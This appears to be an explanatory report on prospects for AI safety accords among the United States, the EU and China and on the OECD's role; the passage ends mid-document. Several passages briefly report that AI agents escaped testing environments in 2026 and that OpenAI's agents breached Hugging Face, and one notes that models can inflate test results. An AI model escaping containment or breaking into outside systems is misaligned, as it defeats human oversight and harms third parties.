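# AI safety accords among the United States, the European Union and China, and the part the OECD can play

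## What a safety accord would be, and who would have to join

An AI safety accord is an agreement between governments to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It can be a joint statement with no legal force or a treaty that binds every state that ratifies it. As of December 2026, no binding accord on AI safety has the United States, the European Union and China all as parties. The "Zurich Accord" and "Geneva Accord" that some websites attribute to the three do not exist.

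Who has to join depends largely on who builds the technology. American and Chinese companies make nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, cited an estimate of total AI investment at $763 billion in the United States, $97 billion in China, and $46 billion in France and Germany together. They concluded that no broader consensus on military AI is possible unless Washington and Beijing agree. The AI100 project takes the same view of AI risks in general, according to *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("Five-year cycle of AI safety talks has brought no progress"), published in the Russian daily Kommersant (2026). The EU has few frontier developers, but foreign companies have to meet its rules to sell in its large market.

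The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, disagree about whether the world needs common rules. The American government sees no need for global controls, while China does not oppose international oversight within the United Nations, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same split two months later. After the September 2026 summit between the two presidents, the economist García Herrero (2026) complained in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that Europe was not part of the conversation.

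### What governments want to prevent

There is more agreement about the dangers of AI than about the remedy. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), identifies four fears that recur across very different political systems: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help for terrorists who want biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of opinion, and autonomous systems that operators cannot reliably control. Loss of control is the most disputed of these, but it has become less hypothetical. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, point to AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google that escaped their testing environments. They write that these escapes have also intensified the debate about whether AI development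 should slow down. Racing makes all four dangers harder to manage, because a developer that stops to test a model loses ground to rivals that do not. A national law cannot remove that disadvantage, because it binds only one side. This is the main reason to want an accord in addition to three sets of domestic rules.

### From declaration to treaty

Accords differ in legal force. The weakest are declarations, in which governments state shared aims but take on no legal duty. Working arrangements go slightly further, because governments promise something specific and practical, though still without a treaty. The channel that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 for telling each other about serious AI incidents is roughly this kind of accord. Agreements that bind under international law are stronger. The strongest are treaties that national legislatures have approved and governments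 have ratified, meaning that they have formally consented to be bound.

The word "treaty" has a broader meaning in international law than in American constitutional law. In international law, it covers any agreement that states intend to have legal effect between them, as *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, explains. In American constitutional law, it covers only agreements that the president has ratified with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

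A low rung does not mean an empty promise. Non-binding instruments can carry significant moral and political incentives for compliance, according to Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide that the Congressional Research Service wrote for American legislators. Nor does legal form settle how detailed an accord is. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set precise limits on uranium enrichment and gave inspectors access to Iranian sites, yet the Obama administration treated it as a political commitment with no binding force. The weakness showed when the presidency changed hands. On that reading of the deal, neither international nor domestic law stood in the way of an American exit, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* noted in May 2018, and President Trump pulled out that same month. (Some lawyers disagreed, because a UN Security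 Council resolution had arguably turned parts of the deal into law.)

### Rule, verification and enforcement

Whatever its level, an accord meant to change behaviour needs a rule, a way to check that the parties keep it, and a consequence for breaking it.

Suppose the rule is that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations unless outside experts test it for dangerous abilities. A hundred thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total in about twelve days. South Korea's AI law, a Chinese standards framework and an American draft bill all use markers near 10²⁶, according to a GCSP essay, and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposes a band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ as an international reference point. The essay presents that group's case for a global compact, so it probably overstates the convergence somewhat. The title of a Brookings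 briefing from the same month, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), emphasizes divergence instead.

Verification is how one party becomes confident that another is keeping the rule. With a compute threshold, the American and Chinese governments would each need some way to learn what the other country's data centres are running. That is hard because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Each side also has commercial and military secrets on those machines that it does not want inspectors to see.

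Enforcement covers whatever makes a breach unattractive. The mildest form is that the other parties stop keeping the rule too. International law allows for this, because a material breach by one party can give the others a right to withdraw. Harsher forms include trade measures such as import bans, export bans and tariffs. Enforcement depends on verification, since a government that cannot show that a breach took place will struggle to persuade others to take on the burden of punishing it.

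Governments have so far made the most progress on the rule. Many already ask developers for tests before release or reports afterwards. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report safety incidents, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reports. But under these arrangements each government oversees only developers subject to its own law. None of them lets the American or Chinese government see what laboratories in the other country are doing.

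### How the United States commits itself

An American president has several ways to enter an accord, and the choice affects how long the promise is likely to last.

| Form | Binding in international law? | Whose approval it needs | How the United States can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | No | The president's | The president can drop it at any time |
| Sole executive agreement | Yes | The president's | The president can end it, subject to its notice period |
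| Congressional-executive agreement | Yes | The president's and a majority in both houses of Congress | Scholars dispute whether the president can act alone when Congress approved it after signature |
| Treaty in the American sense | Yes | Two-thirds of the Senate, then the president's | Disputed, and the courts have declined to decide |

U.S. presidents seldom use the option in the last row, a treaty approved by the Senate, because 34 of the 100 senators can block it. Mulligan cites estimates that executive agreements make up more than 90 percent of the country's international agreements. David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California San Diego, also points to the difficulty of getting the Senate to agree in Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties*.

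The Paris Agreement on climate change shows the drawback of the easier route. Other governments saw the United States join and leave twice in about ten years. President Obama joined by executive agreement. President Trump announced in 2017 that he would leave, but the agreement imposes a waiting period, so the exit took effect in late 2020. President Biden rejoined by sending a letter. Trump gave notice again on his return to office, and the second exit took effect in January 2026.

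Senate approval makes an exit harder to justify in law, though perhaps not much harder in practice. The Senate consented to the UN climate convention of 1992 by 92 votes to none, but in January 2026 the administration announced that it would leave that as well. Trump's memorandum of 7 January 2026 covered the convention and ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations in total, 31 of them UN entities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether a president alone may end a treaty the Senate approved. When President Carter did so in 1979, the Court left the dispute to the politicians. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that Congress should have a part in such exits, including exits from political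 deals like the one with Iran, but presidents have not acted on that view.

An AI accord would also be hard to enforce within the United States. The laboratories it would restrain are private companies, and American courts cannot enforce many international agreements until Congress passes a law to implement them. A non-binding accord does not change the government's legal powers. The June 2026 executive order rejected mandatory licensing of frontier models. A president who promised that American companies would stay below a compute limit would probably have to ask Congress for the power to hold them to it.

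### How the European Union and China commit themselves

The EU can sign international agreements in its own name, but only on matters where its 27 member states have given it powers. It has sole power over trade policy and shares power with the states over the internal market, the legal basis for most of its AI legislation. The states keep control of their armed forces and, under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, of national security. The EU could therefore handle most of an accord on the testing and sale of commercial models. An accord that covered military systems would need the member states to join as parties in their own right, and their parliaments could delay or reject it.

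The European Commission, the EU's executive, first asks the Council, where the member governments sit, for permission to negotiate a treaty. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to negotiate United Nations Framework Convention* records one such request, made in September 2025 for talks on a UN tax protocol. Once the negotiators have a text, the Council decides whether to conclude the agreement, usually after the European Parliament consents. Treaties often need special clauses to fit this arrangement. Most give each state one vote, but some let a regional organisation vote on behalf of its members that are also parties. The non-profit group KEI (2024) found that the EU is the one that asks for these exceptions and benefits most from them. An AI treaty would need a similar clause for the EU to join.

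In China, the leadership of the Communist Party decides in practice whether to enter an accord, and the state then gives that decision legal form. Under the constitution, the State Council (the central government) concludes treaties, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones, and the president carries out that decision. The Standing Committee does not reject what the party leadership has settled, so China has no counterpart to the 34 senators who can stop an American treaty, and no rival party that might take office and withdraw. A Chinese signature may therefore be more durable than an American one for as long as the leadership finds the accord useful. But outsiders would find it harder to check whether China was keeping its promise, because no opposition party or independent court is likely to expose a breach. Both sides therefore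 have reason for distrust, since an American promise might not survive the next election and a Chinese breach might go undetected.

### What the OECD is

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that gathers data, compares national policies and writes common standards. It has grown from 20 founding countries to 38 members, mostly wealthy market economies. The OECD's *How to apply effective governance to harness the benefits of A.I* (2026) lists the United States and 22 of the 27 EU states as members, but not China. Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania are among eight countries in OECD accession talks, so the overlap with the EU may grow.

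The OECD's founding treaty, the *Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (UK Treaty Series, 1962), gives the organisation the aims of economic growth, development and trade, but not security. The treaty provides for two main kinds of act: decisions, which legally bind the members, and recommendations, which do not. The OECD regards a recommendation as a political commitment and expects the countries that accept it, its adherents, to do their best to carry it out. The OECD's 2019 AI Principles are a recommendation.

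Both kinds of act need the mutual agreement of all members, so any one government can block either. A government that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can abstain, and the act then applies to the other members. A decision binds a member only after that member has completed its own constitutional procedures. If the other members wanted a binding decision on frontier models, the United States could therefore block it or let it pass without being bound by it.

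The EU has a unique status at the OECD. A protocol to the founding treaty provides that the European Commission shall take part in the organisation's work. According to the OECD, the Commission has almost the same rights as a member country. Its representative can speak at any point, propose changes and help to draft legal acts, but the Commission has no vote and no formal part in adopting those acts. The 22 EU states that belong to the OECD vote for themselves.

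Those members are mostly allies or close trading partners. Kerry and colleagues expect like-minded countries to cooperate most deeply on AI, and wider groups to find less common ground. But a group without China is too narrow for an accord meant to restrain both leading AI powers, and an OECD decision cannot bind China because it is not a member.

The founding treaty leaves two ways to bring China closer. The OECD may conclude agreements with non-member states, and a treaty negotiated there binds whichever states become parties to it. The OECD may also invite non-members into its work. China has been a Key Partner since 2007, together with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, and an older OECD brochure, *Active with China*, listed eleven bodies and projects in which China took part and seven legal instruments to which it adhered. An OECD committee can bring in a Key Partner as an Invitee,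 who attends meetings and pays no annual fee, or as a Participant, who pays a fee, joins in other committee work and supplies information. The committee can do either without prior approval from the Council, the body in which all members sit. The closest status, Associate, requires Council approval and adherence to the main legal instruments in the committee's charge. For the committee that oversees AI policy, those would presumably include the AI Principles.

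## The OECD principles of 2019 and the reporting framework that followed

The OECD AI Principles of May 2019 were the first AI standard that governments agreed among themselves. They are not binding, but the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them, and EU legislators borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD has since added a questionnaire for AI companies and a public record of AI accidents.

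The OECD's work on AI began in 2016 with a forum on the technology's future. Two years later its digital policy committee agreed to set up a group to identify principles that would help people trust AI. The group, made up of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's paper into a draft, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, according to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The process took a year from the committee's decision to set up the group. Treaties usually take much longer, and the OECD probably moved faster largely because the principles are not legally binding.

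Forty-two countries signed up to the principles at once: the 36 OECD members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, as Ethnos' *Greece and another 41 countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* reported. The United States was among them, and Alexander (2019), in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, gave its reasons on behalf of a Commerce Department agency. She wrote that OECD members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation, so the United States could promote innovation there while working on difficult policy questions. This argument for working through the OECD leaves little room for China.

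### Five values and five tasks for governments

The first half of the Recommendation sets out five values for everyone involved with AI:

- AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality.
- Those who build and run AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- They should make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, and give anyone whom its output harms the information to challenge it.
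- AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifetime.
- The organisations responsible should answer for how their systems work, keep track of data and decisions, and manage risks at every stage.

The second half is for governments, which should invest in research, support the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their rules so that developers can test systems in controlled settings, and prepare workers for change. They should also cooperate with one another, including on common technical standards and statistics that can be compared between countries.

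Safety is the value that matters most for an accord on dangerous AI. AI systems should "not pose unreasonable safety and/or security risks", whether people use them normally or misuse them in foreseeable ways. But the Recommendation does not define an unreasonable risk or give a test or threshold for one, so two governments could treat the same dangerous model in opposite ways and both claim to follow the text.

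Ministers revised the Recommendation in May 2024, largely because of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Under the main addition on safety, people should be able to safely override, repair or shut down systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. This is the closest the Principles come to addressing the fear of losing control of AI. The revision also added language on misuse, false information and the environment. It encouraged governments to make their AI rules work together, because so many countries were writing them by then. The passage on risk management moved from the safety value to the accountability value and now covers cooperation with suppliers and users.

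### How the wording spread to China and the EU

In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI, the G20 leaders welcomed the G20 AI Principles, which were drawn from it, at their Osaka summit. The G20 includes the United States, the EU and China, so all three have endorsed the same text on AI since 2019. China did so without joining the OECD or adhering to its Recommendation.

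The G20's endorsement is weak evidence of real agreement. The G20 principles are non-binding, and they repeat the OECD's call for respect for democratic values, a clause the Chinese government presumably did not expect to change how it governs. The wording is general enough that each government can interpret it to fit its own practice. Still, a negotiator who wants a sentence on robust and safe AI can start from one that Beijing has already accepted. The endorsement does not cover the OECD's 2024 clause on overriding and shutting down AI systems, because the G20 principles are based on the 2019 version.

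The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more influence on law. Under the wording that the OECD adopted in November 2023, a machine-based system counts as AI if it infers from its input how to produce results that can affect its surroundings, such as a forecast, a text or a decision. The EU AI Act of 2024 follows this wording closely. The word "infers" separates AI from ordinary software that only follows rules written by people. With a shared definition, a company can use roughly the same test in Paris and Tokyo to decide whether its product counts as AI. Because a simple spam filter can also meet the definition, an accord on frontier models would need a further criterion, such as a threshold for training compute.

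The number of adherents has grown slowly. The OECD (2024) told its Council that 46 countries adhered in December 2023, including all 38 OECD members and eight others. According to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 as one of ten non-members, which puts the count at 48 countries. The EU also adheres as an institution. China does not, although the Recommendation is open to non-members.

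### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France wanted to go beyond principles and proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientific assessments inform climate negotiations. Every G7 country except the United States supported the idea at the 2019 Biarritz summit.

The first Trump administration changed its mind in 2020. It wanted to shape the new body and create a coalition to isolate China, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024). It disliked any association with the climate panel, so the founders chose a different name, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The United States also supported housing the partnership at the OECD and suggested basing it on the OECD AI Principles. GPAI began in 2020 with 15 founding members, including India and the EU.

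The Global Partnership on AI soon ran into trouble over its structure. Centres in Montreal and Paris organised the expert groups, so Canada and France controlled most of the substantive work and other members felt little ownership of it. This also made funding difficult, because governments find it very hard to fund a centre that belongs to another government, and the founders had kept contributions minimal or voluntary to attract members. Staff turned over often, and the work lost momentum.

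The members also disagreed about what GPAI was for. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that officials should set policy in places such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. Brookings found that this confusion frustrated the experts and left GPAI with few useful results, while the OECD's own experts produced definitions and a classification of AI systems that governments could use. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Designers of a secretariat for an AI accord could treat that as a minimum, since the accord might require inspections, which GPAI never had to carry out.

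In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. OECD members and non-members now take part on an equal footing. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the partnership to 46 countries and the EU, according to the OECD. A newcomer must adhere to the AI Recommendation, show an active role in responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate experts, and pay €20,000 a year. The existing members then decide by consensus whether to admit it, as the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* explains, so the United States or any other member could keep China out.

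### How the Hiroshima reporting framework works

The OECD's most practical contribution to AI safety began with a request from the G7. At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 countries started a process on the risks and benefits of generative AI. On 30 October, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the American policy group CAIDP, their leaders agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions for developers, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly on their systems, and helping users to recognise AI-generated content.

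In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organisations applied the voluntary code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions under seven headings: how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes, who is responsible inside the organisation, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it funds, and how it serves wider human interests.

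An organisation that wants to take part must answer every question and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's staff then check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work. The OECD states in its rules that they do not assess the substance of the answers. They publish the report in full and list the organisation, with its logo, on a public page. To stay on the page, the organisation must report again at least every 12 months.

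The only penalty is removal from the list. The OECD may remove an organisation that supplied information it did not believe to be accurate, acted inconsistently with its report, missed the yearly deadline or ignored a request for more information. A missed deadline is easy to spot, but a false statement about safety testing would probably come to light only through a journalist, a whistleblower or an accident. An organisation that honestly reports weak safeguards breaks no rule. The OECD says that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code.

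### Who has reported

The table counts the reports in the list kept by the OECD, by the country of the organisation that filed them.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Other countries | 3 | 2 |
| China | 0 | 0 |
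| Total | 25 | 35 |

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, so the framework includes several of the companies that matter most to an accord. Google also took part in the first round, according to *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, an OECD press release reposted by EACCNY. Meta and xAI did not report in that round. Many of the other organisations are far from the frontier, including the Paris public transport operator and a South Korean preparatory school.

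No Chinese organisation has reported, and under the rules none based in China can. An organisation is eligible only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or adheres to the AI Recommendation, and China does none of these. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore might qualify, because Singapore is a GPAI member, but none has tried. The rule also affects countries that support the Hiroshima process. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations from 13 members of the process's Friends Group, which Japan leads, could not report under the framework's first version. The 13 include Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

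### What the reports reveal

The OECD and outside reviewers drew different lessons from the first round of reports. The OECD's press release highlighted increasingly sophisticated methods of assessing and reducing risk, such as adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. *How are AI developers managing risks*, the analysis by Perset and Fialho Esposito behind the press release, describes what organisations reported about their own practices. Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed others. They found the answers in the reports high-level and hard to verify.

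Part of the difficulty was that organisations reported on different things. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one focused on its models. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores that would let an outsider judge whether the tests worked. Some of the largest developers, which had the most to report, mainly referred readers to documents on their own websites. Those pages can change after the report is filed, so readers may not see the version the company relied on.

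The questionnaire was partly to blame, because many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which addresses some of these complaints. Model developers, companies that build applications and companies that only use AI now get questions suited to their role. Several questions combine tick-boxes with written explanations, so that a reader can count how many organisations report a practice and see how they carry it out. Version 2.0 also adds questions on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. More than 50 organisations promised to report, according to the OECD (2026). France's Mistral AI was one of them, but it was not on the list at the end of November. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* repeats that staff will not verify the substance of the reports.

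The OECD has begun to publish what it learned from the 31 reports it received between June and September 2026. The first article, *Inside AI risk management*, introduced the new version and its participants. The second, *Governing agentic AI*, was published on 1 December and covers AI agents, which 26 of the 31 organisations build or use. Twenty of those 26 reported specific ways of identifying agents' risks, and 16 explained how they manage agents from development to retirement. Only eight described risk assessments that look beyond the model to the tools it can use, the data it can reach and the systems it connects to.

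The last figure is the most useful for safety. When AI agents escaped from testing environments in 2026, part of the danger came from what they could connect to, which a company could miss if it examined only the model. A government could reasonably use this finding to ask its own developers about their practices. But the figure counts only the organisations that described such an assessment. Some of the other 18 may carry one out without mentioning it, and nobody has checked what the eight reported.

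### A common language for accidents and tests

The OECD also runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers media reports of harm and near misses from around the world. This required agreed definitions. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test before somebody stops it from doing any damage.

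The distinction matters for any accord meant to give early warning, because governments would want to hear about near misses as well as accidents. In 2025 the OECD added a common framework for incident reports. The OECD says countries can share the framework's basic structure and adapt the rest to their own laws. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency to which China belongs, used much the same definition in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) and described the OECD framework as a step towards standard reporting worldwide.

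A monitor built on media reports can record only what becomes public. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, examined this problem after AI agents had broken into outside companies. The public learned of these cases from independent researchers, government testers, and the companies involved. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Common definitions would make such reports easier to compare across borders, but they would not oblige anyone to file one, and a laboratory in China or the United States could still leave a serious event undisclosed.

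Testing raises a similar problem, because an accord that required safety tests before release would need tests whose results both the United States and China trusted, and those do not exist yet. The OECD has published trial indicators that compare AI systems with human abilities, but it does not test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Professor Lee Tiedrich's OECD paper, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, points out that current tests often fail to predict how AI performs in real use. Models can produce inflated results, and test settings can differ from those where people use AI.

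The OECD can reach countries outside its membership through the United Nations. In September 2024 the two organisations announced they would work together on regular, evidence-based assessments of AI's risks and opportunities. China is a UN member, so this joint work could introduce Chinese officials to OECD methods without raising the question of OECD membership, though it would not give the OECD any authority over Chinese companies.

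### How far this work prepares an accord

Supporters of the reporting framework expect it to work gradually. Bogen and colleagues describe a path on which public reports make companies examine themselves, comparison with competitors improves their practices, and governments move towards shared standards. There is some evidence for the last step. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. Two CeSIA researchers reported in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that 80 percent of the questions concern matters that EU rules also cover. Of those, 58 percent aligned strongly or partially with the rules, a little under half of the whole questionnaire. A company can therefore reuse much of its European paperwork, and an accord between the EU and other OECD countries could start from questions that many developers already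 answer.

That is useful preparation for the rule in an accord, but much less useful for verification. An unchecked statement from a rival's company will not reassure a government that doubts the rival's promise. Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations disclose which parts of their reports independent auditors have examined, who the auditors were and what they found. This would help customers and regulators in countries that trust one another's auditors. But American officials would be unlikely to accept a Chinese auditor's word about a Chinese laboratory without some access of their own, and Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept an American auditor's word about an American one.

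Consequences are easier to add. Governments could favour organisations with good reports when they buy AI systems or award funding, as Bogen and colleagues also suggest, and would not need a treaty to do so. But unless someone checked the reports' contents first, this would reward good writing as much as safe models.

The OECD could also put more pressure on governments through peer reviews of AI safety. Its AI Index, which the OECD (2026) introduced in February, compares national policies using common indicators to measure how far countries have carried out the AI Recommendation. This puts less pressure on governments than the peer reviews that OECD-based bodies use in tax, where officials from other countries examine a government's compliance. A peer review of AI safety would at least give someone the job of looking for failures. To include China, the members would have to admit it on terms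 that Beijing accepted, but they have so far built their AI institutions around the Recommendation, to which China does not adhere.

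## The summit declarations, from Bletchley in 2023 to Paris in 2026

The United States, the EU and China have signed the same summit declaration on AI only twice, at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Neither text contains a specific promise to test a dangerous model or hold one back. When governments tried to be more precise, at least one of the three did not join. None of the declarations is legally binding.

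| Declaration | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Not at launch | Commission president signed | Not at launch |
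| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Some member states signed, but not the EU itself | Did not sign |

### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government held the first AI safety summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm if people misused them or their makers failed to control them. They agreed to study these risks together and to write policies suited to their own circumstances. The agreement on policies left every government free to regulate as it liked, which made the text easy for rivals to sign. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the summit that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI.

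On the second day, the United States, the EU and several allies went further, agreeing with leading companies that governments should help to test new models before and after release. China had joined the others in describing the danger but was not part of this agreement.

The gap widened at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which made innovation and inclusion goals alongside safety and supported cooperation between national AI safety institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included models that could help someone obtain biological or chemical weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign, perhaps partly because the ministers were building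 on a text that the leaders had agreed without China.

Common thresholds would have given governments what a rule on frontier models needs most, a shared point at which developers must act. The ministers wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds.

### What companies promised at Seoul, and whether they kept it

Companies made more precise promises at Seoul than governments did. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Four more joined later, including Nvidia and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

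Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or release it. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering these commitments by the Paris summit in February 2025. But the companies set their own thresholds, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they respected them.

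The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check, and companies' record on it is mixed. METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. All twelve were among the 20 companies that had made the Seoul commitments, either at the summit or later. METR's count did not include the other eight, among them all three Chinese signatories. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline and finished its framework in August 2025.

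It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and not publishing details of its safety tests until weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's institute, had examined the model. Both sides could claim to be right, because the commitments require openness about safety work but set no deadline for publishing a particular model's test results, and they let companies withhold sensitive commercial information.

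The promise to hold back a dangerous model is the most important and has proved the hardest to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short, arguing that this would not help while competitors carried on. Companies' voluntary promises have not removed this pressure to race.

### Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026

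France and India chaired the summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and the EU, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It dealt with access for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and market concentration, and treated safety as one aim among many. Investment drew much of the attention. President Macron announced €109 billion in private investment in France, and the president of the European Commission said the EU would mobilise €200 billion, according to a committee record of the French Assemblée nationale.

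The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. The British government, by contrast, said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions about national security. A stronger text on security might therefore have persuaded the United Kingdom to sign, but probably not the United States.

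A year later in New Delhi, nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including China, the EU and, this time, the United States. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI") describes its seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras, with aims such as making AI resources more widely available. The French safety centre objects that governments listed voluntary projects that others could join but took on no duty to restrain their developers.

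The United States signed the declaration without changing its position on oversight. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who led the American delegation, said at the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing was consistent with that view because the declaration set no binding rules. The New Delhi summit is therefore good evidence that the United States, the European Union and China will take part in the same talks, but not that they agree on what to do about dangerous models.

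### The network of safety institutes

The most practical result of the early summits is a network of government bodies that test AI models. The leaders at Seoul backed the idea, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, but Chinese research institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025.

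The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, after two of its members did the same. The British institute replaced the word with "security" in February 2025, and the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes a technical body, which may make it easier for the American government to remain a member.

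The network's members have learned mostly about testing methods from their joint tests. In a pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. In a larger exercise in 2025, members tested two models in ten languages, including French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Safeguards tended to work somewhat less well in languages other than English, and the testers found that they could not rely on another AI model to grade the answers without human checks. A third exercise tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

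This joint testing is slow work, but an accord would need it. If two institutes can test the same model and get different answers, a government accused of breaking a rule can blame the method. The exercises so far were easier than testing under an accord would be, because the network's members are on friendly terms and the models were already public. Testing a rival's unreleased model would require access to its laboratories, and no member of the network has that access to a Chinese laboratory. The closest precedent is between allies. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the companies' consent.

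### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

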